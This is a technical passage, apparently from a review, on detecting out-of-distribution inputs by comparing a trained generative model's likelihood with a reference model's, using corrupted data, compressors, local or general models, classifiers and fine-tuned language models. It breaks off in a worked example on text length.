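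The effect of **coordinates** cancels as well. Recording f(x) instead of x divides every density by the same local change in volume, |det(∂f/∂x)|, which cancels in the ratio p_ref(x)/p_in(x). In the earlier example, x had density 2x between 0 and 1, and recording x³ reversed the order of the densities at 0.1 and 0.9. With a reference that is uniform in x, the ratios at these two points are 5 and 0.56. For x³, the reference densities are 33.3 and 0.41 and the data densities are 6.7 and 0.74, so the ratios are still 5 and 0.56.

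Le Lan and Dinh explain that a plain likelihood threshold depends on coordinates because a density is a ratio of probability to volume, and changing coordinates changes the volume. Replacing volume with a second distribution makes the ratio independent of coordinates, though someone still has to choose that distribution. The invariance also holds only for given distributions. If a distribution is learned instead, a network trained on x³ might learn a different approximation from one trained on x.

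**Model errors** cancel if the two models share them. Without the assumption that p_θ = p_in, the same derivation gives

E_in[R] = KL(p_in‖p_θ) − KL(p_in‖p_ref)

E_out[R] = KL(p_out‖p_θ) − KL(p_out‖p_ref)

This more general form matters because the reversal on images may be mostly a modelling error. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) argue that it is in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*. They expect no overlap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN, in which case a perfect model would need no reference. If real models p_θ and p_ref both overrate smooth images by the same factor, that factor cancels in R. The ratio can therefore help under either explanation of the reversal, though for different reasons.

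Zhang and colleagues also show that a wrong model can detect out-of-distribution inputs better than a perfect one when p_in and p_out overlap. If a badly fitted p_θ were proportional to p_in/p_out, thresholding its likelihood would be optimal. A high AUROC is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the right densities.

### Good and bad references for two Gaussians

In the two-Gaussian example, p_in = N(0, 1), p_out = N(0, 0.1²) and p_θ is perfect. With a Gaussian reference N(0, s²), the score is

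R(x) = −log s + ½(1 − 1/s²) x²

The table gives average scores in nats for three values of s, and the AUROC for a single dimension:

| Reference | Mean R, ID | Mean R, OOD | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 0.1²), the true p_out | −47.2 | +1.81 | 0.94 |
| N(0, 0.9²) | −0.012 | +0.104 | 0.94 |
| N(0, 2²) | −0.318 | −0.689 | 0.06 |

With the true p_out as reference, the average score on OOD inputs is KL(p_out‖p_in), or 1.81 nats, and the ranking is the best possible. The AUROC is still only 0.94 because the two distributions overlap. In 3,072 dimensions the overlap practically disappears.

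The wide reference N(0, 2²) reverses the ranking again, even though it covers everything p_in covers and more. The OOD inputs are 2.50 nats from this reference in KL divergence, which exceeds the right side of the condition, 1.81 + 0.32 = 2.13. In 3,072 dimensions, the gap between the averages is about 1,140 nats in the wrong direction. For any s above 1, R rises with x², so it ranks inputs exactly as the plain threshold does, and adding the second model doesn't help.

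Using N(0, 0.9²) as the reference gives an optimal ranking, even though it is a very poor model of p_out and almost a copy of p_in. This is because R and the true ratio both fall as x² rises, for any s below 1. The reference fails the stricter requirement of Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem by a wide margin, since p_out is 1.70 nats from it and p_in only 0.012.

So a reference must exceed p_in by the largest factor on the inputs where p_out does, but it need not be close to p_out. Being broad or a good density model does not guarantee that it meets this requirement. The condition on KL divergences is weaker because it concerns only averages, so many individual pairs of inputs can still be ranked in the wrong order.

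A small difference between p_ref and p_in is enough here because both densities are exact. The averages for N(0, 0.9²) are only 0.12 nats apart, so small errors in a learned model could easily change the order. A reference further from p_in in the right direction leaves more room for error.

### Why unlabelled data can serve as a reference

Suppose we cannot collect OOD inputs separately but do have a pile of unlabelled inputs, some familiar and some not. If a share w of them is OOD, they follow the mixture

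p_mix(x) = (1 − w) p_in(x) + w p_out(x)

Dividing by p_in(x) gives

p_mix(x) / p_in(x) = (1 − w) + w · p_out(x) / p_in(x)

For any w above zero, the right side is an increasing function of p_out(x)/p_in(x). A ratio that uses the mixture therefore ranks every pair of inputs in the same order as one that uses the true p_out, and gives the same ROC curve. Blanchard and colleagues use this to reduce novelty detection to an ordinary classification problem, with the familiar sample as one class and the unlabelled sample as the other. They do not need to know w, and their general proof does not require densities.

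A set of unlabelled inputs can reveal unfamiliar data that no single input would reveal. A model of CIFAR-10 may assign an ordinary likelihood to one image of a house number, but thousands of these images make the unlabelled sample more concentrated in one region than familiar data alone would be.

The equality holds for exact distributions, but it is harder to use when w is small. At w = 1%, p_mix/p_in is 0.99 for an input with zero probability under p_out, 1.00 for one that is equally likely under both p_in and p_out, and only 1.99 for one that is 100 times more likely under p_out. An error of a few hundredths of a nat in either log-likelihood would put inputs at the low end of this range in the wrong order.

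If a detector meets the limit on false positives but flags a smaller share of the unlabelled data than the best detector would, Blanchard and colleagues show that the share of OOD inputs it catches falls short of the best detector's by at most that difference divided by w. With w = 1%, flagging half a percentage point less of the unlabelled data can mean missing 50 percentage points more of the OOD inputs.

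Dilution matters much less if the two distributions are far apart. Published Glow results suggest that a model trained on SVHN assigns house numbers about 1,000 bits more log-likelihood per image than a model trained on CIFAR-10 does. If house numbers made up only 1% of the mixed sample, the ideal score for such an image would fall by only log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. The practical difficulty would then be learning what house numbers look like from the few in the sample.

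If w is zero, p_mix equals p_in and the ratio is 1 everywhere. A model trained on the unlabelled sample will still differ from p_θ by chance, but those differences don't indicate which inputs are OOD. Blanchard and colleagues therefore also propose a hybrid detector that uses the density threshold in this case.

### Five theorems about the ratio

The mixture result is one of five theorems that Chen and colleagues use to justify detecting OOD inputs by fine-tuning. They derive the theorems from five assumptions, which they also observed to hold in their experiments. Their *KL-based indicator* is the ratio score with a reference p_ω trained on OOD data. Such data are unavailable in practice, so they treat the indicator as an ideal to approximate.

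The first part of Theorem 1 is that the indicator, with a cutoff of zero, performs equally well if the two datasets swap roles. For the AUROC this follows from the definition, because swapping the roles changes the sign of R and exchanges the labels, so every correctly ordered pair stays correctly ordered. With exact distributions, the mean of R is −KL(p_in‖p_out) for ID inputs and KL(p_out‖p_in) for OOD inputs, so a cutoff of zero lies between the two means. It does not make the two error rates equal. In the one-dimensional Gaussian example, it wrongly flags 17% of ID inputs and misses 3% of OOD inputs, and swapping the roles exchanges these figures.

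The second part, that the log-likelihoods of ID inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, needs an extra assumption, such as that the log-likelihood is a sum of many weakly dependent terms. The claim is false for a uniform p_in, because every input then has the same log-likelihood.

**Theorem 2** is the mixture result, and it is correct for exact distributions.

According to Theorem 3, the KL-based indicator can do better than likelihood on any pair of datasets where likelihood already works well. According to Theorem 4, it does better than every ratio score that compares p_in with some other smooth distribution g. Both follow from the Neyman–Pearson lemma if the indicator uses the exact p_in and p_out and "better" means "at least as good". The lemma does not require g to be smooth or likelihood to work well.

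Theorem 4 does not guarantee a strict improvement, because g could be the mixture of p_in and p_out, which by Theorem 2 does exactly as well as p_out. The reference N(0, 0.9²) in the Gaussian example also does exactly as well as p_out. If the indicator uses trained models, Theorem 4 fails, because g could then be the exact p_out and do better.

**Theorem 5** leads to fine-tuning. It concerns a model p_γ trained on a mixture of ID and OOD inputs, as unlabelled test data would be. According to the theorem, using p_γ as the reference can give a better AUROC than the KL-based indicator, provided that p_γ has a higher average likelihood on the mixture than the combined model (1 − w) p_θ + w p_ω. The combined model is a natural comparison because, by the mixture argument, using it as the reference ranks inputs exactly as the KL-based indicator does.

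However, if p_θ = p_in and p_ω = p_out, nothing can beat the KL-based indicator. Theorem 5 does not contradict this, because its condition cannot be met in that case. The combined model is exactly p_mix, and no model has a higher average likelihood on p_mix than p_mix itself. Theorem 5 can therefore apply only when p_θ or p_ω is imperfect, and a single model trained on the mixture may then correct the pair's errors.

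Even then, a higher likelihood does not ensure a better ranking. In the Gaussian example, suppose p_θ is exact and p_ω is N(0, 0.9²), a bad model of p_out. A perfect model of the mixture has a higher likelihood than the combined model, so the condition holds. But the KL-based indicator already ranks inputs optimally, so the perfect model can only match it.

The experiments fit this more modest reading. Over the 92 pairs of datasets that Chen and colleagues tested, the KL-based indicator had an average AUROC above 0.99 with each of three kinds of model, while second models trained on the unlabelled test sets averaged between 0.978 and 0.987. Chen and colleagues cite how close these averages are as support for Theorem 5. The results support the claim that unlabelled data make a good reference, but the second models did slightly worse on average than the indicator they were supposed to be able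 to beat.

None of the theorems covers fine-tuning on a single input. The Neyman–Pearson lemma compares two fixed distributions, but fine-tuning on each input x produces a different reference model for each one. Fine-tuning can raise the likelihood of x whether or not x is in-distribution, so using the likelihood gain as a score needs a separate justification.

### No single p_out

There is no single p_out, however, and the lemma guarantees nothing when the reference models the wrong one.

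A wrong guess about the OOD distribution can make the ratio perform worse than the likelihood alone. In the Gaussian example, the reference N(0, 0.1²) is optimal for OOD inputs that cluster near zero. If the OOD inputs come from N(0, 2²) instead, the same score has an AUROC of 0.30 in one dimension, while thresholding the likelihood alone gives 0.70.

Zhang and colleagues prove that for essentially any score computed from a single input, even one that uses the exact p_in, there is some other distribution on which the score does no better than chance. They construct this distribution by moving probability among inputs that share a score, which leaves the distribution of scores unchanged. With zero-mean Gaussians, for instance, R depends only on x². Drawing x from N(0, 1) and removing any minus sign leaves x² unchanged, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5. In 3,072 dimensions, every coordinate of such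 an input would be positive, which would happen with probability 2^−3072 under N(0, 1), yet the AUROC would still be 0.5. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) cites related results showing that OOD detection is not learnable in general without assumptions about the distributions, however much data one has.

These results apply to every detector, so they are not a reason to prefer the plain threshold. The plain threshold also assumes a p_out, the uniform distribution, which is a bad assumption for photographs. Le Lan and Dinh favour ratio methods partly because these methods make the assumption explicit, so others can criticise it.

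A detector can also allow for several kinds of unfamiliar input. If the reference is a weighted mixture of candidate distributions, the lemma applies to the mixture, so the score has the highest average detection rate over the candidates, using the same weights, at each false positive rate. It may still detect inputs from one candidate poorly, particularly one with a small weight, and there is no guarantee for inputs from other distributions.

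Kim, Shin and Kim, in *Locally Most Powerful Bayesian Test for Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Deep Generative Models*, choose the alternative by a formal rule instead of fixing one p_out in advance. Their test uses the Bayes factor, the ratio of how well each of two hypotheses accounts for the data. They pick the alternative that maximizes the probability that this factor exceeds a set threshold. The choice then depends on the model and on which alternatives the rule may consider.

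Another response is to keep the proxy but account for uncertainty in the ratio. Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*, looked for unknown objects in driving scenes. They pasted objects from another dataset into training images and trained a classifier to tell their features from familiar ones. With equal numbers of both, the classifier's odds estimate p_ref(x)/p_in(x) without modelling either density. An ordinary classifier gave overconfident ratios where it had little training data, so they trained one that outputs a distribution over possible ratios. Their method had an average false positive rate of 2.5% on five benchmarks, the lowest among the leading methods they compared. Allowing for uncertainty can reduce false alarms from a biased proxy, but an object unlike anything they pasted in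 could still get a low ratio.

How well a reference works on OOD inputs it was not designed for is therefore mostly an empirical question, which Zhang and Wischik leave open. They cite evidence that real images from other sources are better proxies than altered copies of the training images. They attribute this to the real images being more similar to the OOD test sets, or overlapping with their domains. If they are right, some of the measured advantage depends on the choice of test sets and could shrink on inputs that resemble neither the training data nor the reference data.

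## Choosing and training the reference model

Since p_out is not known in advance, choosing a reference model means guessing what ID and OOD inputs have in common. Some reference models need only the ID training data, while others need a large collection of outside inputs.

### Training on corrupted copies

Ren and colleagues developed their reference model for bacterial DNA. They trained an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence and predicts the next letter, on 250-letter fragments of DNA from ten genera discovered before 2011. The OOD test fragments came from 60 genera discovered after 2016. Thresholding the LSTM's likelihood gave an AUROC of only 0.626.

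*GC-content*, the percentage of letters in a sequence that are G or C, caused much of the trouble. It ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria and strongly affected the likelihood. An unfamiliar fragment could get a high likelihood because of its GC-content, even if it had none of the patterns typical of the ten training genera.

To remove such effects, Ren and colleagues assume that each letter belongs either to a background part x_B, which follows general statistics such as GC-content, or to a semantic part x_S, which carries patterns specific to the training data. If the two parts are independent, then p(x) = p(x_B) p(x_S), and the ratio score splits as well:

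R(x) = [log p_ref(x_B) − log p_θ(x_B)] + [log p_ref(x_S) − log p_θ(x_S)]

If both models have learned the background equally well, the first bracket is close to zero and only the semantic part remains. One can compute R without knowing which letters are background and which are semantic.

The reference therefore has to learn the background but not the semantics. Ren and colleagues use the same architecture as for the trained model and train it on corrupted copies of the same data. They select each position with probability μ and put a random letter there. With μ = 0.2, a fragment with 70% GC-content still has 66% on average. But a ten-letter pattern survives intact only about 20% of the time, even though a quarter of the random letters match the original. Optionally, they penalize large weights in the reference model, with strength λ, which makes it less likely to memorize details.

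The ratio raised the AUROC on the bacteria to 0.732 with corruption alone and to 0.755 with the weight penalty, compared with 0.697 for the best classifier-based method. The resulting score was roughly independent of GC-content. The ratio's AUROC was still modest, and it varied widely between genera. It was 0.904 for *Moorea* but only 0.514 for *Leclercia*, the test genus closest to the training data. An ensemble of 20 classifiers reached 0.807 on *Leclercia*, so the fragments contained usable information that the ratio missed.

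The same method worked better on images. With PixelCNN++, a later version of PixelCNN, the AUROC rose from 0.095 to 0.931 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and from 0.089 to 0.994 for FashionMNIST against MNIST. In the FashionMNIST experiment, the log-likelihood tracked the share of black pixels, with a correlation of 0.85, much as it had tracked GC-content. Small set-up choices also mattered, and rescaling the pixel values before feeding them to the network lowered the FashionMNIST AUROC to 0.936.

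### A file compressor as the reference

A lossless compressor can serve as the reference model, so there is no second model to train or tune, and the only choice is which compressor to use. An ideal code for a distribution p gives x a length of −log₂ p(x) bits, so one can treat a compressor's output length L(x) as −log₂ p_ref(x). The ratio score of Serrà and colleagues is then the image's code length under the trained model minus its compressed length, both in bits.

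Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021), in *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, give average code lengths for a PixelCNN trained on CIFAR-10 and for FLIF, a modern image compressor. For a CIFAR-10 photograph of average length, the PixelCNN needs 3.12 bits for each of the 3,072 colour values and FLIF needs 4.19, so R = 9,585 − 12,872 = −3,287 bits. The same calculation for other images gives:

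| Average image | PixelCNN | FLIF | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 9,585 bits | 12,872 bits | −3,287 bits |
| SVHN house number | 6,543 bits | 9,001 bits | −2,458 bits |
| CelebA face | 10,230 bits | 13,640 bits | −3,410 bits |

The house number now scores 829 bits higher than the photograph, as it should. The face scores slightly lower than the photograph, so judging by these averages, the compressor doesn't help with faces.

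Serrà and colleagues suggest zero as one possible cutoff, because a positive score means the compressor predicted the image better than the trained model did. All three scores here are negative because the PixelCNN predicts images better than FLIF does, even images it wasn't trained on, so a cutoff of zero would accept the house number. Serrà and colleagues also suggest setting the cutoff from the scores of ID images, which avoids this problem.

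Using Glow and FLIF, Serrà and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.950 for SVHN, 0.863 for CelebA and 0.736 for CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 other classes. The choice of compressor can determine how well detection works. For a Glow trained on FashionMNIST and tested on MNIST, the AUROC was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000.

These results are probably too good. *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks through Hierarchies of Distributions* (Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues, 2020) points out that Serrà and colleagues compared OOD images with the ID images used for training, whose likelihoods had been directly maximized. In Serrà and colleagues' own control with Glow, their score separated CIFAR-10 test images from CIFAR-10 training images with an AUROC of 0.618, when a fair comparison should give 0.5. When Schirrmeister and colleagues repeated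 the method with PNG compression and held-out ID images, they got an AUROC of 0.754 for SVHN.

The correction can also make detection worse. A Glow trained on SVHN detected CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 0.983 from the likelihood alone, but only 0.744 after Schirrmeister and colleagues subtracted the PNG size. Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020) got 0.518 for the same pair with their own Glow in *Likelihood Regret*. Photographs are more complex than house numbers, and subtracting the complexity removes a difference that helps the plain likelihood threshold tell them apart.

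### A model that sees only nearby pixels

Compressors such as PNG and FLIF predict each pixel from its neighbours. Zhang and colleagues train a reference model with the same restriction, an autoregressive network in which each pixel depends only on earlier pixels within a distance h, the *horizon*. They set h = 3, so the model predicts each pixel from 24 others: seven in each of the three rows above and three to the left. Samples from it have plausible texture but don't depict anything.

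They justify the ratio by writing the full model as a product of a local and a non-local part:

p_θ(x) = p_local(x) p_nonlocal(x) / Z

Here Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. With p_local as the reference, R(x) = log Z − log p_nonlocal(x), so a high score means the image is unlikely under the non-local part. They prefer this to splitting an image into background and semantic pixels, which may not suit every picture. However, p_nonlocal can always be defined as the ratio of the other two, so the equation itself assumes very little. The main assumption is that ID and OOD images share their local structure and differ in the rest.

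They tested this by comparing the full and local models, both trained on CIFAR-10:

| Test images | Full model, bits per dimension | Local model, bits per dimension | Average R per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.12 | 3.25 | −399 bits |
| SVHN | 2.13 | 2.13 | 0 bits |
| CelebA | 3.33 | 3.35 | −61 bits |

Seeing the whole image helps with CIFAR-10 but hardly at all with the other two sets. What the full model has learned about larger structures is therefore specific to CIFAR-10, and R isolates this part. R's AUROC was 0.969 for SVHN and 0.949 for CelebA, up from 0.113 and 0.602 with the full model's likelihood. On CelebA, R clearly improves on the compressors, though by less than the paper's comparison suggests. The paper lists 0.736 and 0.535 for the compression score on CelebA, but Serrà and colleagues reported those figures for CIFAR-100. Their CelebA figures were 0.863 and 0.776.

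The horizon h must stay short because, as it grows, the local model approaches the full one and R approaches zero for every image. With FashionMNIST as the ID set, the average scores of ID images and MNIST digits differed by 0.35 bits per dimension at h = 1 but by only 0.09 at h = 5.

Zhang and colleagues left out CIFAR-100 because it shares classes with CIFAR-10, so their tests give little evidence of how well the method detects OOD photographs that resemble the training data. Inputs that are unfamiliar only in their fine texture should also be hard to detect, since both models would assign that texture a low likelihood and its effect on the score would partly cancel.

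### A model of images in general

One can instead train the reference on a large collection of outside images. Schirrmeister and colleagues use one million random images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a broad set of small photographs from the web. They train a Glow model on this sample, then continue training a copy on the ID images to get p_θ. The assumption is that the reference learns what all natural images have in common, so that R measures only what is particular to the ID set.

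With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, the AUROC rose from 0.088 to 0.939 for SVHN, from 0.693 to 0.892 for LSUN (a set of scene photographs), and from 0.517 to 0.668 for CIFAR-100. Unlike the PNG correction, this reference also helped where the likelihood already worked. With SVHN as the ID set, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 rose from 0.983 to 1.000 (rounded).

CIFAR-100 is hard to detect because specializing the model to CIFAR-10 saves few bits. The general model encodes CIFAR-10 test images at 3.41 bits per dimension and the specialized one at 3.36, a saving of only about 150 bits per image. For SVHN the saving is 0.28 bits per dimension, or about 860 bits per image. CIFAR-10 is so varied that a model of it differs little from a model of photographs in general, which leaves a weak signal for detecting other photographs.

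The two models should have the same architecture, so that differences in how well each architecture predicts images largely cancel. When Schirrmeister and colleagues compared a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 with a PixelCNN++ trained on Tiny Images, the AUROC for SVHN fell to 0.166. PixelCNN++ predicts images better than Glow does, and its advantage is larger on CIFAR-10 than on SVHN, so the score rose more for the CIFAR-10 images. The opposite mismatch, a PixelCNN++ with a Glow reference, happened to work well, with an AUROC of 0.948.

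How general the reference should be depends on the application. In a test on brain scans, one type of MRI image was in-distribution and three other types were OOD. The AUROC was 0.533 with the likelihood alone, 0.683 with the Tiny Images reference, and 0.783 with a reference trained on all four types of scan. This last reference had seen the OOD types in training, so it corresponds to having a mixed sample of familiar and unfamiliar data.

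Training took two to eight days on a single graphics card, depending on the set-up. One general model can then serve as the reference for many ID sets, and for text, a pretrained language model can be the reference. If no suitable general collection exists, Schirrmeister and colleagues offer an alternative that needs no reference model. It scores an image by the log-likelihood contribution of only the last stage of a Glow model, which encodes the image's overall shapes. This score gave an AUROC of 0.929 for SVHN but only 0.600 for CIFAR-100.

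The general images can also help train p_θ itself. Schirrmeister and colleagues added a classification loss that penalizes failing to tell Tiny Images from ID images using the scaled ratio score. This raised the AUROC for CIFAR-100 from 0.668 to 0.845. However, the two generative models trained this way act partly as a classifier, so generative models may not be needed at all.

### Estimating the ratio with a classifier

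A classifier's odds can estimate the ratio directly, as in the road-scene detector of Hölle and colleagues. If ID inputs have the label 0 and equally many reference inputs have the label 1, Bayes' rule gives, for the best possible classifier,

P(1 | x) / P(0 | x) = p_ref(x) / p_in(x)

The logarithm of the odds is therefore an estimate of R(x). Unequal numbers of the two kinds only add a constant.

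*Beyond the training set* (2023) applies this approach to protein design too, where an optimizer can move its proposed sequences away from the data its predictions rely on. Some detectors look different but are equivalent to the ratio. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) considers a method that trains a classifier to give ID and OOD examples different "energies". At the optimum, the energy is a linear function of the probability that x is in-distribution, so it ranks inputs as the ratio does.

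However, a trained classifier can be far from the best possible one. Ren and colleagues trained one to separate ID images from corrupted copies, so its odds should have estimated the same kind of ratio as their two generative models. Its AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN was 0.508, compared with 0.931 for the generative models. A classifier only has to learn what separates its two training samples. Scattered random pixels are easy to spot, and learning to spot them teaches it nothing about SVHN's clean images of house numbers.

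Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Class Ratio Estimation*, tried two other kinds of reference data. One consists of enlarged crops of the ID images, which should keep the local texture but lose the overall content. The other is Tiny Images. In both cases they mix in the ID images themselves, which leaves the ideal ranking unchanged and ensures that the reference covers everything in p_in. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, the AUROCs were:

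| Unfamiliar images | Cropped ID images as reference | Tiny Images as reference |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.980 | 0.982 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.547 | 0.859 |
| LSUN | 0.370 | 0.973 |
| CelebA | 0.583 | 0.965 |

On SVHN alone, the crops appear as good as Tiny Images, but on LSUN they rank the images in the wrong order. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, however, the crops did better than Tiny Images on both SVHN and LSUN. The 0.859 for CIFAR-100 as the OOD set also needs some caution, because both CIFAR sets consist of pictures from Tiny Images, which makes this reference unusually close to that OOD set.

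When the two samples are too easy to tell apart, the classifier can reach near-perfect accuracy without learning the ratio. Zhang and colleagues reduce this problem, called the *density chasm*, by adding the same Gaussian noise to both samples. The distributions then overlap more, and the classifier cannot use the noise level to tell them apart. This made the AUROC much more stable over 1,000 passes through the training data.

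In their 2025 road-scene work, Hölle and colleagues give the classifier features from a large pretrained vision network instead of raw pixels. The network turns each patch of 14 × 14 pixels into 1,024 features, and three small layers then estimate the ratio from them. Features from the network's early layers worked poorly because they contained too little information about what the patch showed.

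To allow for uncertainty, the classifier outputs an amount of evidence for each label, e₀ for familiar and e₁ for unfamiliar. The ratio is (e₁ + 1)/(e₀ + 1), which equals 1 when there is no evidence either way. At cutoffs that caught 95% of OOD pixels, this classifier had an average false positive rate of 2.5%, compared with 4.41% for an ordinary classifier on the same features. On a benchmark with real boxes and pallets on the road, which look little like the pasted objects, the rate fell from 6.63% to 1.20%. The method still misses parts of unfamiliar objects that also occur on familiar ones, such as the tyres of a trailer.

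### Failures on variational autoencoders

Neither Ren and colleagues nor Serrà and colleagues had tested their scores on VAEs. Xiao and colleagues did, and with CIFAR-10 as the ID set they obtained these AUROCs:

| Unfamiliar images | Likelihood threshold | Corrupted-data reference | PNG reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.193 | 0.265 | 0.912 |
| CelebA | 0.465 | 0.447 | 0.641 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 0.792 | 0.994 |
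| Single colour | 0.258 | 0.470 | 1.000 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.032 |

The corrupted-data reference barely improves on the plain likelihood threshold for SVHN, and the PNG reference fails almost completely on random noise, which the plain threshold detects perfectly. Both references do better with a VAE trained on FashionMNIST, with AUROCs of 0.924 and 0.946 for detecting MNIST.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the SVHN result to the VAE's loss of detail. The corrupted-data score depends on how much better the main model predicts individual pixels than the reference model does. A VAE must compress an image's 3,072 values into a code of only 100 numbers, which smooths out the detail in both models and weakens the contrast between them.

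A simplified calculation shows how the contrast can vanish. Their reference had μ = 0.2, so random values replaced a fifth of the pixels. Suppose the corruption doesn't change the codes. Where the main decoder gives the correct value a probability q, the reference decoder then gives it 0.8q + 0.2/256, and the contribution to R is

log(0.8 + 0.2/(256q))

This falls as q rises, so R tends to rank images much as the plain likelihood does. In a PixelCNN, corruption also alters the neighbouring pixels that the model uses for each prediction, so the two models differ in more than the added noise. The calculation fits the results for SVHN and random noise but not the large improvement on MNIST, so in practice the corruption probably changes the codes as well.

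Xiao and colleagues attribute the PNG result to the narrow range of VAE likelihoods. Their VAE scored 4.12 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 and 5.98 on noise, a gap of 1.86, compared with 5.33 for Glow and 6.60 for PixelCNN. PNG needs about 8 bits per dimension for noise and, by the figures in the local-model paper, 5.87 for CIFAR-10. Because this gap of more than 2 bits is larger than the VAE's, subtracting the PNG size makes noise look more familiar than the CIFAR-10 images.

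The 5.98 for noise is probably in nats, the unit that Xiao and colleagues use when they discuss the gap, because uniform random noise has an entropy of 8 bits per dimension and no model can average less than that on it. In bits, the VAE's figures would be 8.63 for noise and 5.94 for CIFAR-10. R would then average about +0.6 for noise and +0.1 for the photographs, so noise would correctly score higher. If the experiment subtracted sizes in bits from likelihoods in nats, the mixed units could account for much of the 0.032. Even in consistent units, the margin would be small because this VAE would compress photographs no better than PNG does.

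Xiao and colleagues concluded that VAEs need a different score, and proposed one that refits the encoder to each input.

### Tuning on other unfamiliar data

The corrupted-data reference has two settings to choose, μ and λ. If μ is too small, the reference is nearly a copy of p_θ, and if it is too large, the reference doesn't learn the background either. Ren and colleagues say that μ between 0.1 and 0.2 works well in most of their experiments, but they chose the exact values by measuring AUROC on a validation set of OOD inputs, separate from those in the final test. For the bacteria, the validation inputs came from 60 genera discovered between 2011 and 2016. For CIFAR-10 they were grey versions of its own images, and for FashionMNIST they were the letters of NotMNIST.

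This does not expose the detector to the test data, and fitting two numbers provides much less information about OOD inputs than training on OOD examples would. But choosing a validation set means guessing p_out, and that guess can greatly affect the results. On NotMNIST, without the weight penalty, the AUROC was 0.358 at μ = 0.1 and 0.795 at μ = 0.3, so the best value lay outside the recommended range.

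Ren and colleagues also tried tuning without real OOD data, using ID images with 2% of their pixels replaced at random. This led to μ = 0.1 instead of 0.3. The resulting detector had an AUROC of 0.958 on MNIST, slightly below the 0.996 achieved after tuning on NotMNIST. However, the same settings, μ = 0.1 and λ = 100, had given an AUROC of only 0.414 on NotMNIST. A detector can therefore do well on one OOD dataset and worse than chance on another, and tuning on the simulated data did not reveal this.

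Tuning is easier to defend for the bacteria. Biologists discover new genera every year, so recent discoveries are a natural stand-in for future ones, and a laboratory would have data on them. Simulated data, made by replacing 10% of the letters, led to the same settings. That rate was based on how much the genomes of related bacteria typically differ. Tuning on the grey CIFAR-10 images is more questionable. Earlier work had shown that models give these images too high a likelihood, so tuning on them favours settings that correct an error already known to affect SVHN.

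An evaluation with tuned settings therefore measures how well the method works when some unfamiliar data are available and resemble what comes later, which is a narrower task than detecting unknown inputs. Even with tuning, the method doesn't always work well. Xiao and colleagues tried μ = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on their VAEs and kept the best value, which still gave only 0.265 on SVHN.

### The options compared

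| Reference | Data needed besides the ID set | Cost | Main known failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same architecture, corrupted inputs | None for training; real or simulated OOD data for tuning | A second full model for each ID set | Close relatives of the training data; SVHN with a VAE |
| Lossless compressor | None | Compressing each input | Can spoil a likelihood that already works; results vary by compressor |
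| Local model | None | A second, small network | Score vanishes if the horizon is too long; little evidence on similar photographs |
| General-image model | A large, varied, unlabelled collection | One large model, reusable for other ID sets | Mismatched architectures; similar photographs |
| Classifier | Reference examples: altered ID data, outside images or pasted objects | One classifier, no generative model | Learns shortcuts if the samples are easy to separate; overconfident on inputs unlike either sample |

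## Using a language model before and after fine-tuning as the pair

For text, a pretrained language model can serve the same purpose as the general-image model does for photographs, because it has learned from a huge and varied body of writing. Many organisations have also fine-tuned a copy on their own documents. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses these two models as the pair in the ratio score.

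### How the score works

To recognise legal documents, for example, one fine-tunes a pretrained model on legal documents and keeps the original. The fine-tuned copy is the trained model p_θ, and the original, or *base model*, is the reference p_ref. Language models work on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and predict each token from those before it. The score of a new document is therefore a sum over its tokens:

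R(x) = Σ_t [log p_ref(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) − log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})]

A term is negative if fine-tuning made its token easier to predict. A contract should have many such tokens and a low score, while a restaurant review should have few.

The model is fine-tuned once, on ID text, and neither version changes at test time. A large rise in an input's likelihood from the original to the fine-tuned version therefore suggests that the input is familiar. The likelihood gain G instead comes from fine-tuning on the test input itself, so a large gain suggests an unfamiliar input.

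Zhang and colleagues mostly fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. They typically made 10 to 20 passes through the ID data and kept the version with the lowest loss on evaluation data. Before fine-tuning, the two models are identical and R is zero for every text, so any nonzero R comes from fine-tuning. At test time, the detector runs both models on each input. With LoRA, it needs only one copy of the large model in memory, since removing the added matrices gives back the base model.

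*On Prefix-tuning for Lightweight Out-of-distribution Detection* (Ouyang, Cao and colleagues, 2023) justifies the same kind of ratio with Bayes' rule. The fine-tuned model estimates the distribution of ID text and the base model estimates the distribution of general text, so a lower R means a higher probability that x is in-distribution. General text includes some ID text, but as with unlabelled mixtures, this doesn't change the ideal ranking of inputs.

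The argument requires the OOD inputs that reach the detector to resemble the rest of the text the base model learned from. Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that OOD inputs will be meaningful human language. Meaningful language is a tiny part of all possible strings of characters, so this assumption is much more specific than the uniform distribution implied by the plain threshold.

### Text length

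Every extra token lowers a text's log-likelihood, so a plain threshold tends to flag long texts. Suppose a detector receives a long familiar text and a short unfamiliar one, with these invented averages in nats:

| Text | Tokens | Fine-tuned model, per token | Base model, per token | log p_θ | log p_ref | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 300 | −2.0 | −3.0 | −600 | −900 | −300 |
| Unfamiliar | 10 | −3.1 | −2.5 | −31 | −25 | +6 |

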